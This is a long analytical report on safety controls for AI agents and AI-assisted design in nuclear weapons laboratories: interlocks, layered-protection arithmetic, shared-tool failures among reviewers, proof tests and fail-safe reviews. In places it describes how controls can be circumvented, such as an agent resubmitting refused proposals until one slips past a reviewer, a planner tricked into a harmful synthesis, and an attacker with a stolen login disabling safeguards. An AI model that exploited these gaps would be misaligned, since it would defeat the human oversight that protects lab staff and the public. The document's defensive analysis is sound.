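**Incompatibility** means that the strong link opens only in response to a distinctive signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. A short circuit won't produce the right pattern, however much power it supplies.

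**Inoperability** covers accidents so severe that the barrier might eventually fail. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and engineers choose it because it fails early and permanently under conditions such as extreme heat. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does. After that, the weapon can't detonate as designed, even if the barrier later fails.

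The heat that makes a fire dangerous also disables the weapon, so safety doesn't depend on a sensor detecting the fire or a computer responding to it. More generally, when control is lost, physics alone should bring the system to a safe state. An electrical fuse works on the same principle.

Isolation and inoperability carry over well to equipment that an AI agent operates. Incompatibility needs more care, because it relies on a signal that a random event such as lightning would not produce, and an agent that can read manuals and compose messages might easily generate that signal. The signal therefore has to depend on something outside the agent's reach, such as a key that a person turns in a lock with no network connection.

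### When stopping is safe

A radiation shutter is the easy case. Engineers can build it as a heavy block held out of the beam by compressed air. If the air, the power or the computer fails, the block drops and stops the beam. Closing the shutter is always safe for people, so only opening it needs an interlock.

Other processes are dangerous to stop halfway. A chemical reaction that gives off heat may need stirring and cooling until it finishes. An emergency stop that cuts all the power would turn off the stirrer and the cooling pump along with the heater. For such a process, somebody has to define a safe state other than turning everything off.

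The coating machine in China shows how easily people can miss this, even on fairly harmless equipment. When the agent aborted a recipe, the software accepted the command at once, but the full shutdown took about 30 seconds. An agent that took the software's reply as proof of safety would have been wrong during that time. A message box waiting for an operator's click could stall the shutdown entirely. When a fault only paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe holding state. That is mostly a nuisance with an inert gas, but it could be an emergency with a toxic or flammable one.

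The expiring lock has a similar weakness. If an agent crashes while heating a furnace, the lock's expiry lets somebody else take over but doesn't cool the furnace. The furnace's own controller should store the whole sequence, including the cooling, and be able to finish it without the agent.

For processes like these, the most useful interlock acts before the start. It can block the run until there is enough coolant to finish it, the backup power works and the relief valve is in service. *Safe-SDL* also calls for passive devices on pressure vessels, such as rupture disks, which burst at a set pressure and let the contents out before the vessel fails. These devices work even with every computer switched off, though the vent has to lead somewhere safe.

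An even better option is to redesign the process so that stopping it is safe. Adding the catalyst slowly does this if the reaction uses it up about as fast as it arrives. If the power fails, a valve then springs shut and cuts off the supply, leaving little unreacted material. Closing the valve does not help if the whole dose is already in the reactor.

### What an interlock cannot see

An interlock blocks only the states that someone thought of and found a way to sense. The coating machine once ran a whole recipe with no glass in the holder because it had no sensor for the glass. Before the experiments began, its configuration file also had the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. The simulator used the same file, so every practice recipe looked correct but would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine. Penkov and colleagues found the mistake while preparing instructions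 for the agent. No software check could have found it, because the checks relied on the same labels.

The recipes for the two mirrors that were 20% too thick also passed every check, because the recipes were valid even though they produced bad mirrors. Only an X-ray measurement, outside both the agent's control and the safety software, revealed the error. A laboratory needs this kind of independent measurement wherever a product, such as a weapon component, can be defective without the machine ever being in a dangerous state.

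An interlock also cannot detect the purpose of an experiment. The motor limit that protects a detector is the same for a medical study and for an attempt to copy a weapon part. *Safe-SDL* proposes lists of permitted materials as a second defence in case somebody tricks the AI planner into a harmful synthesis. Such lists can block known dangerous substances, but most equipment and many materials have both good and bad uses, so the people who approve the work have to judge its purpose.

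Interlocks are weakest at protecting information. Argonne's accelerator staff and the coating laboratory both treat reading as the lowest level of access and device control as the highest. That makes sense when the worst outcome is a broken instrument. A weapons laboratory may have to reverse this order for some data, because an agent that can only read might still collect secrets, and no later command can undo that.

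## Calculating and testing what the layers protect against

No interlock catches everything, so a laboratory puts several safeguards in series and relies on them not to fail together. The usual way to estimate how often they will is a multiplication:

*yearly rate of harm = demands per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃*

Each P is the probability that one layer fails when a demand arrives. A demand is an unsafe action that someone or something has requested or begun. The formula holds only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

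Engineers call this method layer of protection analysis. Purdue University teaches it as a tree of branching outcomes, in which the accident happens only on the branch where every layer fails. The weapons laboratories already use its vocabulary, for instance in *Instrumented Systems* (2014), part of the Los Alamos engineering manual. A typical safety instrumented system has a sensor, a controller and a device that acts, such as a valve. The Energy Department's *Design of Safety Significant Safety Instrumented Systems* (2011) sets requirements for designing, testing and maintaining such systems at nuclear facilities other than reactors.

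Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a laboratory receives 100 requests a year to change an experiment, and one of them is unsafe. Two reviewers and a hardware interlock check each request, and each fails to stop one unsafe request in 100. The yearly rate of harm is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Then an AI agent starts writing the requests, and the laboratory receives 10,000 a year. If one in 100 is still unsafe, there are 100 demands a year, and the rate becomes 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The risk has risen a hundredfold even though every safeguard works as well as before. The hundredfold rise in requests is illustrative, but the synchrotron agent at Berkeley did cut preparation from hours to minutes.

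AI might also make the requests safer, but it would have to cut the unsafe share from one in 100 to one in 10,000 to cancel the increase in this example. Even a cut to one in 1,000 would leave the risk ten times higher than before.

AI can increase the demands on a safety system even when it has no connection to that system. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American civil nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts itself down more often, some of those shutdowns also trip the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

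A laboratory can also cap the number of demands. Du and colleagues recommend limiting how fast an agent may issue commands. If the agent can send only 50 commands a day, at most 50 a day can be unsafe, and the laboratory can use that limit in its calculation.

### When two reviewers use the same tool

Now suppose both reviewers rely on the same AI tool, which causes a tenth of each one's failures. When the tool misleads one reviewer, it misleads the other too.

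1. Each reviewer fails on 1% of demands. The tool accounts for a tenth of that, so both fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each reviewer's own, unrelated failures have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that these coincide is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
3. The probability that both reviewers fail is therefore 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. With independent reviewers it was 0.0001.
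4. With 100 demands a year and the same interlock, the yearly rate of harm is 100 × 0.00108 × 0.01 = 0.00108, or about one in 900.

The result depends heavily on how much the reviewers share:

| Share of each reviewer's failures that come from the tool | Probability that both fail | Yearly rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 1 in 900 |
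| 50% | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

In the bottom row, the second reviewer adds nothing. A laboratory that had lost a reviewer would know and might slow the work down, but when the reviewers share a tool, both signatures are still on the form and the laboratory still counts three layers.

If the two reviewers share a tenth of their failures, the risk is about 11 times higher, a larger increase than from removing a safeguard that fails one time in ten. The example also favors the tool by assuming that each reviewer still misses only 1% of errors. If reliance on the tool raised that to 6.5%, and a tenth of failures were still shared, the two reviewers together would do no better than one person working alone who missed 1%.

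There seems to be no published measurement of the shared fraction for AI-assisted safety reviews. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) draws on evidence from other fields, including an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems an automated aid had failed to flag. That result would put some teams near the bottom of the table. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute think tank, acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is scarce because few reviewers use AI yet.

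For hardware, the need to count shared causes separately is well established. IEC 61508 is the international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for two redundant channels, which has one term for independent failures and another for common causes, like the sum in step 3. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, add that an event that can disable a whole safety function by itself, such as a power cut, needs its own term.

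The Energy Department allows an ordinary control system, the computers that run equipment from day to day, to count as only one layer, however many safety functions rely on it (DOE, 2015). A laboratory that counts the system as a layer must also maintain it, test it, and restrict operations when it is out of service.

The same rule would suit AI tools. The laboratory should count a tool and all the reviewers who depend on it as one layer. This is somewhat unfair to reviewers who use the tool lightly and check its answers, but they can be counted separately if they pass tests.

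### Faults that stay hidden

A probability per demand suits a reviewer who might slip on any case. A valve behaves differently, because once it sticks, it fails on every demand until somebody finds the fault. The useful number is the fraction of time for which the valve is out of order without anyone knowing. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, so for a device that staff test regularly:

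*P ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2*

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies this to a valve that must close in an emergency. With an invented failure rate of 0.016 a year and a test every four years, P is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.032. The valve would fail about once in every 31 demands, too often to count as one of the one-in-100 layers in the earlier example. Staff would have to test it every 15 months to reach that level.

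The approximation comes from Part 6 of IEC 61508 and assumes that repairs are quick. The standard's fuller formula for a single device multiplies the failure rate by the average downtime, including repair. A three-day repair would raise the result from 0.032 to 0.0321. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the fact that a stuck valve can't fail again, gives 0.0313. Both differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the failure rate.

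A test like this, which makes the safeguard do its job to find hidden faults, is called a proof test. It has to cover the whole safeguard. In the HSE example, staff can't close the valve fully while the plant is running, but they can move it part of the way every three months. This finds faults that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year, while the remaining 0.007 a year stay hidden until the shutdown every four years. P falls from 0.032 to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not bring P below 0.014, because they would still miss the remaining faults.

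For equipment that an AI agent operates, the easy partial test is to send a forbidden command and check that the software refuses it. Because the software will block the command, this doesn't test the limit switch. A full proof test has to bypass the software under safe conditions, drive the motor gently to the switch and check that the motor stops. Someone other than the tester should then confirm that the software protection is back on, since a forgotten bypass would be worse than no test.

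The last layer needs these tests most because it rarely has to stop an unsafe request, and routine operation won't reveal whether it is broken. In the example with 100 demands and independent reviewers, only 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 unsafe requests a year reach the interlock, or one in a century.

Testing every device on the same day causes a smaller problem. All of them are then most likely to be out of order just before the next test, so their hidden faults tend to overlap. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* gives average downtimes of a half, a third and a quarter of the test interval for the first, second and third hidden failures. For three identical devices, the true probability that all are out of order is (failure rate × interval)³ ÷ 4, but multiplying the devices' individual average probabilities gives (failure rate × interval)³ ÷ 8, which is half the true value.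 Spreading the tests evenly through the year removes this error.

### Frequent demands and repeated mistakes

The approximation also fails when demands come often. HSE's rule of thumb is that the number of demands expected between two tests should be much less than one. The low-demand formulas apply only up to about one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures instead of their probability per demand, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Calculation of PFH*.

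A hypothetical interlock with no reviewers in front of it shows why. It breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, so P is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01. Multiplying P by 100 demands a year gives one accident a year. But after the interlock breaks, the next unsafe request arrives about four days later and causes an accident, and then somebody repairs the interlock. It then works for another 50 years on average, so the real rate is about one accident in 50 years.

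The multiplication is too pessimistic in this case, but it makes annual testing look more useful than it is. With an unsafe request every four days, a fault will nearly always cause an accident before the test finds it. A more reliable interlock or fewer unsafe requests would help.

Human failures can also persist. A reviewer who misses 1% of unsafe requests may have occasional lapses, or may have misunderstood a rule about one material and will approve every unsafe request that involves it until someone corrects the mistake. A colleague who took the same training course may share the misunderstanding, and then the two reviewers' errors are not independent.

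Agents add another problem because they can resubmit a refused proposal with almost no effort. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe proposal, and an agent submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming each version is judged independently. The laboratory can prevent much of this risk by sending every new version to the person who refused the last one, with the reasons for refusal, and by limiting the number of attempts.

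### Planted errors, drills and near misses

A planted error is the closest equivalent to a proof test for a reviewer. Someone inserts a known mistake into a draft analysis, sends the draft through the normal process, and withdraws it before it can affect real work. Reviewers know that these tests happen but not which drafts contain the errors. Stein recommends running such blind tests periodically and recording how often reviewers change or reject the AI's findings. If reviewers start to catch fewer planted errors or make fewer changes, they may be trusting the tool too much, even if it is as accurate as before.

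A small example is a study that Stein cites, in which researchers gave trainee doctors deliberately wrong computer readings of heart traces. The trainees' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

A small test can show that a layer is unreliable, but showing that it is reliable takes a much larger one. To show that reviewers miss less than 1% of errors, a laboratory would have to plant about 300 errors and have reviewers catch every one, which few laboratories could manage for each kind of review. If reviewers missed 8 of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, a wide range that still rules out the 1% used in the calculation.

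The choice of errors matters as much as the number. A test that plants only mistakes the AI tool already catches has the same limitation as the partial valve test. At least some of the planted errors should resemble omissions the tool has made, such as the forgotten fire hazard in the shielding example.

A laboratory can also use planted errors to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose it shows the same 200 errors to each reviewer separately, and each misses 10. If their misses were independent, only 0.5 errors would get past both on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05). If six got past both, that would be good evidence that the misses had a common cause or that a few errors were hard for anyone to spot. Repeating the test without the AI tool would help distinguish these explanations.

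Drills test what people do when a safeguard or a tool fails. Asking them in advance isn't enough. Stein describes pilots who said a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but who did shut one down after such an alert in a simulator. In a laboratory, a useful drill might give an operator a misbehaving agent on a simulated instrument and time how long the operator takes to revoke the agent's control and bring the equipment to a safe state. Another would be to switch off the AI tool and do a week's reviews by hand. Stein wants regular exercises of the second kind, which work only if the laboratory has kept the older analysis software, the data and the written procedures.

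Near misses provide evidence between tests. Each unsafe command that a safeguard blocks counts as a demand, and logging these demands gives the first number in the formula. Du and colleagues already advise facilities to keep a searchable log of every tool call, with its inputs and result. Without such counts from the weapons laboratories, outsiders can't do the calculation for any real system.

A laboratory can also use its log to find a wrong assumption long before an accident reveals it. In the running example, the first reviewer is expected to let through about one of the 100 unsafe requests each year. If the second reviewer is stopping ten a year, the first is missing at least 10% of the unsafe requests, and the laboratory should recalculate. A low count is harder to interpret, because it may mean safer requests, a broken sensor, or staff who have stopped reporting near misses for fear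 of blame.

All these results apply to a particular version of the AI system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier evidence of good performance can quickly go out of date when a system adapts to new data. Updating a tool that several reviewers use also changes several safeguards at once. After any update, the laboratory should repeat the planted-error tests, try the forbidden commands again and compare near-miss counts from before and after. It can update one team first and leave the others on the old version for a few weeks.

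Agents can also change without a new model, by saving notes or procedures for later use. Du and colleagues propose that each such change go through evaluation and expert review before it is approved as a numbered version, and that there be a way to undo it. This process is slow, which reduces the benefit of having an agent that learns as it works. A laboratory could reasonably reserve the full process for notes that affect how the agent operates equipment, and spot-check the rest.

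### Fail-safe reviews

Tests of individual safeguards can miss faults in how a large system fits together. For nuclear weapons, the way to find these faults is a fail-safe review, in which independent reviewers periodically examine the weapons and related systems for ways that accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use could happen.

Senator Sam Nunn proposed the first American fail-safe review in February 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and it reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee protected its independence by taking briefings from experts outside government, using red teams (people who play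 the attacker) and considering dissenting views. Nunn co-chairs NTI, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The committee looked for ways to prevent unauthorised use without delaying an authorised order, and examined coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Defense Department acted on the idea, and secondary sources suggest it finished adding coded controls to ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but little public information exists about what became of them.

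Steven Andreasen, who was on the National Security Council staff in the 1990s, says the review led to more than 50 steps. Most of the recommendations are still classified, so outsiders can check very few of them. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews regularly. This would not require a treaty, because each country can examine its own weapons.

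Congress ordered a second American review in the 2022 defence act. It ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, but its findings don't appear to be public. The two reviews were 32 years apart. That gap was too long even for missiles and radios, and it is far too long for AI models that a laboratory may replace every year.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues for reviews that take account of AI. She says debate has focused on keeping a human in control of a launch, while AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. A person who formally makes the decision may have little real control if AI produced the assessment and shortened the time available to question it.

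She writes that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She thinks none of these assumptions is still safe. She adds that most people who build advanced AI models don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand the models.

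Williams doesn't cite an accident or near miss that AI caused in a nuclear system, and NTI has campaigned for fail-safe reviews since 2020. But the layer calculation depends on her three assumptions. If a system doesn't behave as designed, or nobody can test it properly, there is no sound value for P.

Her examples are mostly about military operations, and the 2022 review covered weapons, command systems and early warning. A review with the same scope could easily leave out the laboratories' design and analysis tools. The next one should include them, at least where their output affects a weapon's safety or certification. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends an independent review with access to classified information, experts from industry and science, and follow-up by Congress. Getting that access will probably be the hardest part, given how NNSA has treated the Defense Nuclear Facilities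 Safety Board.

### Attackers and unfamiliar errors

An attacker who has stolen a reviewer's login can look for the weakest safeguard and wait until the interlock is down for maintenance. While it is down, its failure probability is 1, whatever its average over the year. An attacker can also defeat independent layers one after another, so their independence protects much less against attacks than against accidents.

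New kinds of model error are similarly difficult, because a laboratory can't estimate the rate of an error it has never seen. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Any figure for P that depends on an AI model is therefore partly a guess. Multiplying it by a well-measured figure for a valve produces a number that looks more exact than it is, and a laboratory shouldn't present that number as proof that it meets a safety limit like those for warheads.

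The calculation is still useful for comparing options. In the example with the shared tool, the rate of harm was about one in 900 a year. Halving the fraction of failures that the reviewers share would reduce it to about one in 1,700, and halving the number of unsafe requests would reduce it to one in 1,850. Making the interlock ten times more reliable would reduce it to about one in 9,000. The figures are invented, but the interlock would remain the best of these three changes over a wide range of assumptions.

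A laboratory can also calculate the worst case by assuming that every layer dependent on AI has failed. In the example, both reviewers then approve everything, and the interlock alone must stop 100 unsafe requests a year. If it breaks once in 50 years, there will be an accident about once in 50 years. To get back to one accident in 10,000 years, the laboratory would need an interlock that breaks once in 10,000 years, which is not believable for a single switch. The laboratory would have to add a safeguard that uses no AI, or stop most of the unsafe requests before they reach the equipment.

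The equivalent exercise for an attack is to list everything that one stolen account or one disloyal employee could switch off or approve. If the list covers every safeguard, the laboratory has only one layer of protection against that attacker, however many appear in its safety analysis.

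## Accepting a weapon component that AI helped to design

A factory can make a badly designed part without tripping any interlocks, because no machine enters a dangerous state. Simulation, inspection, testing and the judgement of whoever accepts the part should catch the bad design. The fullest public example of AI in that process is Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone that NNSA unveiled in June 2026.

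Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle, not a weapon. Its sensors measure the heat and vibration that a warhead would meet on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, describes it as a concept demonstrator not intended for production. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, thinks it matters mainly for what the method could do for future systems.

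### From specifications to a printed cone

| Stage | Who or what decided | What could stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Laboratory engineers | A colleague who compares them with what the payload needs |
| Thousands of first options | The AI model | Any later stage, since an unused option does no harm |
| First selection | Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer | Comparison with measurements or with a different simulation code |
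| Repeated refinement | Engineers and the AI model together | A full recheck after the last change |
| Final choice | Engineers | Comparison with the original requirements |
| Printing | A 3D printer following the design file | Inspection of the finished metal |
| Test | Engineers, using the flight data | A harsher test before anyone relies on the vehicle |

The stages and decisions come from Williams's account in War on the Rocks. The last column lists checks that would work. Public accounts confirm the flight tests and the comparison with the requirements, but not most of the other checks.

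Williams writes that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, describes the AI's role more modestly in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected an AI model to its simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in place without letting it overheat, and the model would run simulations, compare the results and offer several designs. AI tools also chose where to put sensors and power connections. The engineers still decided what problem to solve and which solution to use.

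The engineers can't have looked closely at every option, though. If the model produced 3,000 options and the simulations kept ten, the engineers would see one in 300. The ranking would not reflect a requirement that nobody had written down. Suppose the specifications omitted the need for a technician to reach a certain connector. Comparing the top-ranked option with the specifications would not reveal the omission, but a technician with a full-size mock-up might find it in a minute.

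According to Turner, one of the main difficulties was getting the different sites to share design files, rather than the AI or the engineering. This kind of work requires shared files, but an error in one could make several checks fail together. If the simulation and the inspection use the same wrong drawing, the part will match the drawing and pass.

The printing took less than six days. Eight lasers fused thin layers of powdered Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy, into seven nested pieces, which staff then separated and assembled. Printed metal can contain hidden flaws that are not in the design file, so even a perfect simulation of the design can't reveal them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that measures a part layer by layer during a different kind of printing. The laboratory tried it on a component too large for an ordinary CT scan.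 Because the system measures shape, it can miss weaknesses inside a correctly shaped part.

### What the flights and figures show

NNSA (2026) reported two successful flight tests in May, in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over an army test range in Utah. According to SIGNAL Media, both vehicles were smaller versions, and the team recovered only one. Sandia describes the vehicle dropped on 19 May as half-scale. These accounts include no flight by the 11-foot version.

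The drops were also much less severe than the re-entry the design is meant to withstand. Even with no air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres a second, with about 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could test stability, telemetry and some vibration, but not the heat of re-entry. Sandia also tested the design in wind tunnels but did not publish the results. For a separate project called Atrax, it used a rocket to measure re-entry conditions, which Sandia Lab News explains are hard to reproduce on the ground.

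Two successes would prove little about reliability, even in perfect conditions. With 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above 78%, because a vehicle that failed 78% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20.

The savings are the government's own figures, and they don't quite agree:

| Claim | Who made it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times cheaper | NNSA and Sandia | About $67,000 to $133,000 for a vehicle that used to cost $1 million to $2 million |
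| Perhaps ten times cheaper per flight test | Williams | About $100,000 to $200,000, if the vehicle is the main cost |
| Seven times faster | NNSA | About three and a half months for two years' work |
| Five months, where two years is normal | Sandia | Nearly five times faster |

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, such as the cost of printing one vehicle and the cost of a whole test. Sandia's five months run from October 2025 to March 2026 and so leave out the later drops in Utah. Counting to May makes the project about three times faster than normal, although the usual two years may not include a drop test either. The cost figures may or may not include the engineers' salaries and the time on two of the government's most powerful computers. Turner says his team has data from similar projects to compare against, and publishing that comparison would answer most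 of these questions.

Even if the totals are right, they don't show how much of the saving came from AI. Printing all seven pieces at once saved a lot of time by itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already flown a 3D-printed titanium vehicle, and its *Fine-tuning flight testing* presents that test as a big step towards frequent, cheap flights. Building a vehicle in-house also lets the laboratories avoid waiting for a place in the military's crowded test schedule. To isolate the effect of AI, a second team would have to design the same vehicle with the same printer and simulation codes but no AI model.

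NNSA calls Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission, but according to Sandia's dates, the work began a month before the executive order that created Genesis.

Independent reporting adds little to NNSA's account. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) relies on it, and 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* repeats the agency's figures and notes that the method has yet to be shown to scale beyond one proof of concept. No outside group appears to have published an assessment of the flight data. Still, going from no design to several printed vehicles in five months is quick for a government project, and an AI model plausibly saved engineers a lot of tedious simulation set-up.

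### Certifying a warhead without exploding one

A test vehicle is a good place to try a new design method because losing one costs money and little else. A warhead, however, has to work after decades in storage and must not go off in a fire. The laboratories can't check this by exploding one, because the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence to show that a warhead is reliable and safe.

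Much of the evidence for accepting a component comes from simulation. Staff first verify that a code solves its equations correctly and then validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements. Some of these measurements come from new experiments on materials, components and mock weapons, including flights with no nuclear material on board. Others come from past nuclear tests, and a code that can't reproduce their results is a poor basis for predicting how a weapon would perform.

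The laboratories then compare the uncertainty in the prediction with the margin, which is the gap between what a part is predicted to do and the least it must do. Suppose a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the simulation predicts 130, so the margin is 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 15 units, the margin is twice the uncertainty, which is fairly comfortable. If it could be wrong by 40, the uncertainty exceeds the margin and nobody should approve the part. Estimating the uncertainty honestly is usually the hard part, and experts can disagree about it.

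That is one reason for peer review between laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore developed their own codes and design traditions, so each can question assumptions that the other takes for granted. Each director also has a red team, a group of experts who challenge the laboratory's conclusions. Some of these experts have served at more than one laboratory. Don Haynes of Los Alamos spent seven years on Livermore's red team and has chaired his own laboratory's, according to his biography for OpenAI's June event with the directors.

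A design is certified when it enters the stockpile. Every year after that, the directors of the three laboratories assess the safety and effectiveness of the weapons they are responsible for. By law, they must also say whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem. Their assessments go to the energy and defence secretaries, then to the President and Congress, so a director can report a problem in writing to people outside the laboratory's own management.

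AI could weaken some of this independence without anyone intending it. Scientists at all three laboratories can use the same OpenAI model on Venado. If Los Alamos uses it to analyse a component and Livermore's reviewers use it to check the analysis, both laboratories may make the same mistake, which their separate codes would have exposed. The reviewing laboratory should do at least part of its work without that model. Haynes's knowledge would be valuable on a red team, but he now runs the office that leads Los Alamos's adoption of AI, so the team also needs members with no stake in the tools.

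The evidence from old tests is also becoming less direct. For years the laboratories mostly extended the lives of existing warheads and reused parts. They are now designing a new submarine warhead, the W93, and making new components, according to Los Alamos's director (Mason 2026, *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century*). A component that an AI model found by searching unusual shapes might differ even more from anything that was tested.

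Aires Tide is not relevant to most of this, because it had no nuclear explosive package to certify and its designers did not have to show that it would stay safe in a crash or still work in 30 years.

### How a surrogate model goes wrong

An AI system usually needs surrogate models to search thousands of designs. Engineers train a surrogate on full simulations of a limited set of designs, and it can be very accurate on similar designs but badly wrong on others.

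A bracket that holds an instrument in a vibrating vehicle makes a simple example. The shaking at the instrument depends on *r*, the frequency of the vibration divided by the bracket's natural frequency. Ignoring friction, the bracket multiplies the shaking by

*1 ÷ (1 − r²)*, for *r* below 1.

Suppose engineers train a surrogate only on stiff brackets, with *r* between 0.1 and 0.5. A simple curve, 1 + 1.33*r*², fits them all to within about 2%. Then an AI agent looks for the lightest bracket. Thinner brackets bend more easily, which lowers their natural frequency and raises *r*. At *r* = 0.95, the surrogate predicts that the bracket will roughly double the shaking, but the real formula gives a factor of ten because the bracket is close to resonance.

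Testing the surrogate on additional stiff brackets would not reveal the error. The agent's search also leads to the designs that the surrogate gets wrong, because light brackets score well. Either a full simulation of the winning design or a cheap test on a shaking table would catch the error.

A surrogate can also reproduce errors in the simulation it was trained on. If the full simulation leaves out a gap that opens when the metal heats up, the surrogate will leave it out too. Agreement between surrogate and simulation is therefore a kind of verification, and only an experiment can provide validation. Ahrens and colleagues note in NNSA's strategy that complex models may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, while the agency has relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of nuclear tests. Simulated data will have to supply the remaining examples.

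The strategy proposes building physical laws into the models, so that a surrogate can't predict, for example, that energy appears from nowhere. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Vidya project has worked on this and on learning from sparse data since 2019. Such methods should reduce the errors, but a prediction can obey every law the engineers included and still be wrong about friction or a weld.

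The surrogate's extra error adds to the uncertainty that is compared with the margin. In the earlier example, the margin was 30 and the uncertainty was 15. If a surrogate adds an uncertainty of 20, and the two errors are independent, the total is √(15² + 20²) = 25, only slightly less than the margin. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the total could be 35, which exceeds the margin. A laboratory that used the surrogate only to search for designs, and ran the full simulation on the final design, would not have to add the 20.

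One use of AI in the strategy looks risky for this reason. Ahrens and colleagues hope that it will help to reduce the margins in specifications for the conditions a weapon must survive, before experimental data are available. If engineers expect a shock of 100 units but are unsure, they might design for 150. If a model's prediction seemed more accurate than their own estimate, they might design for 120 instead to save weight. If the true shock were 130, only the larger margin would have protected the part. Some margins may well be too generous, but it would be wiser to cut them after the experiment.

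### More AI, more need for validation

One of the laboratory directors made the same connection between AI and experiments at the OpenAI event. The laboratories have used computers for decades, but the director said "we don't actually believe what our modeling and simulation tells us" until they have convinced themselves that it is real. An expert can at least trace how the result of an ordinary physics code follows from the equations. People understand little of how an AI model reaches its conclusions, which the director said "adds a premium" to verification and validation.

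This view is sensible, but it suggests that AI may save less than promised. If AI makes design easier and validation more valuable, laboratories will need more experiments for each component they accept, or at least better ones, and those experiments take time on scarce machines. A laboratory that puts all its savings into more design work will have more candidates than it can test.

The directors also want the cautious parts of their laboratories to move faster. One of them said that weapons staff are slower to adopt new tools because mistakes have serious consequences and the work "has to be right". Management used to let them adopt tools at their own pace, but the director no longer thought that was good enough. Some of this caution may be habit, but some of it is a safeguard, and managers should find out which is which before they remove any of it. A target for the number of validated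 uses of AI would be safer than one for the number of people using it.

Los Alamos's research agent, URSA, shows where design work is heading. It reads the scientific literature, suggests designs, runs calculations with surrogate models and uses the results to improve its next suggestions. The demonstration at the event was about improving an explosive charge, which the speaker jokingly said was for mining. The speaker gave no error rate and no comparison with human designers. Because URSA relies on surrogates, its best designs need the same check as the light bracket.

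### Agents for weapon components

The Genesis Mission would bring similar agents into the design of actual weapon components. Under the challenge in the July 2026 list, they would handle much of the work from setting up simulations to planning tests. Livermore has already built agents that install, troubleshoot and tune simulation software on its supercomputers, while people guide them and check the results.

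The published safeguards for the challenge are mostly general promises of human supervision and responsibility. They don't specify how many steps an agent may take between checks, how accurate it has to be, or who will validate it. Classified plans may contain more detail.

The most important missing detail is whether the same agents may prepare both a design and its test. Suppose a component has to survive a shock of 200 units, but an agent copies the figure as 20. The agent runs a simulation at 20, finds a light design that survives, and plans a laboratory test at 20. The part passes both, and the designer receives a complete and consistent file, even though one copying error has invalidated two normally separate kinds of evidence.

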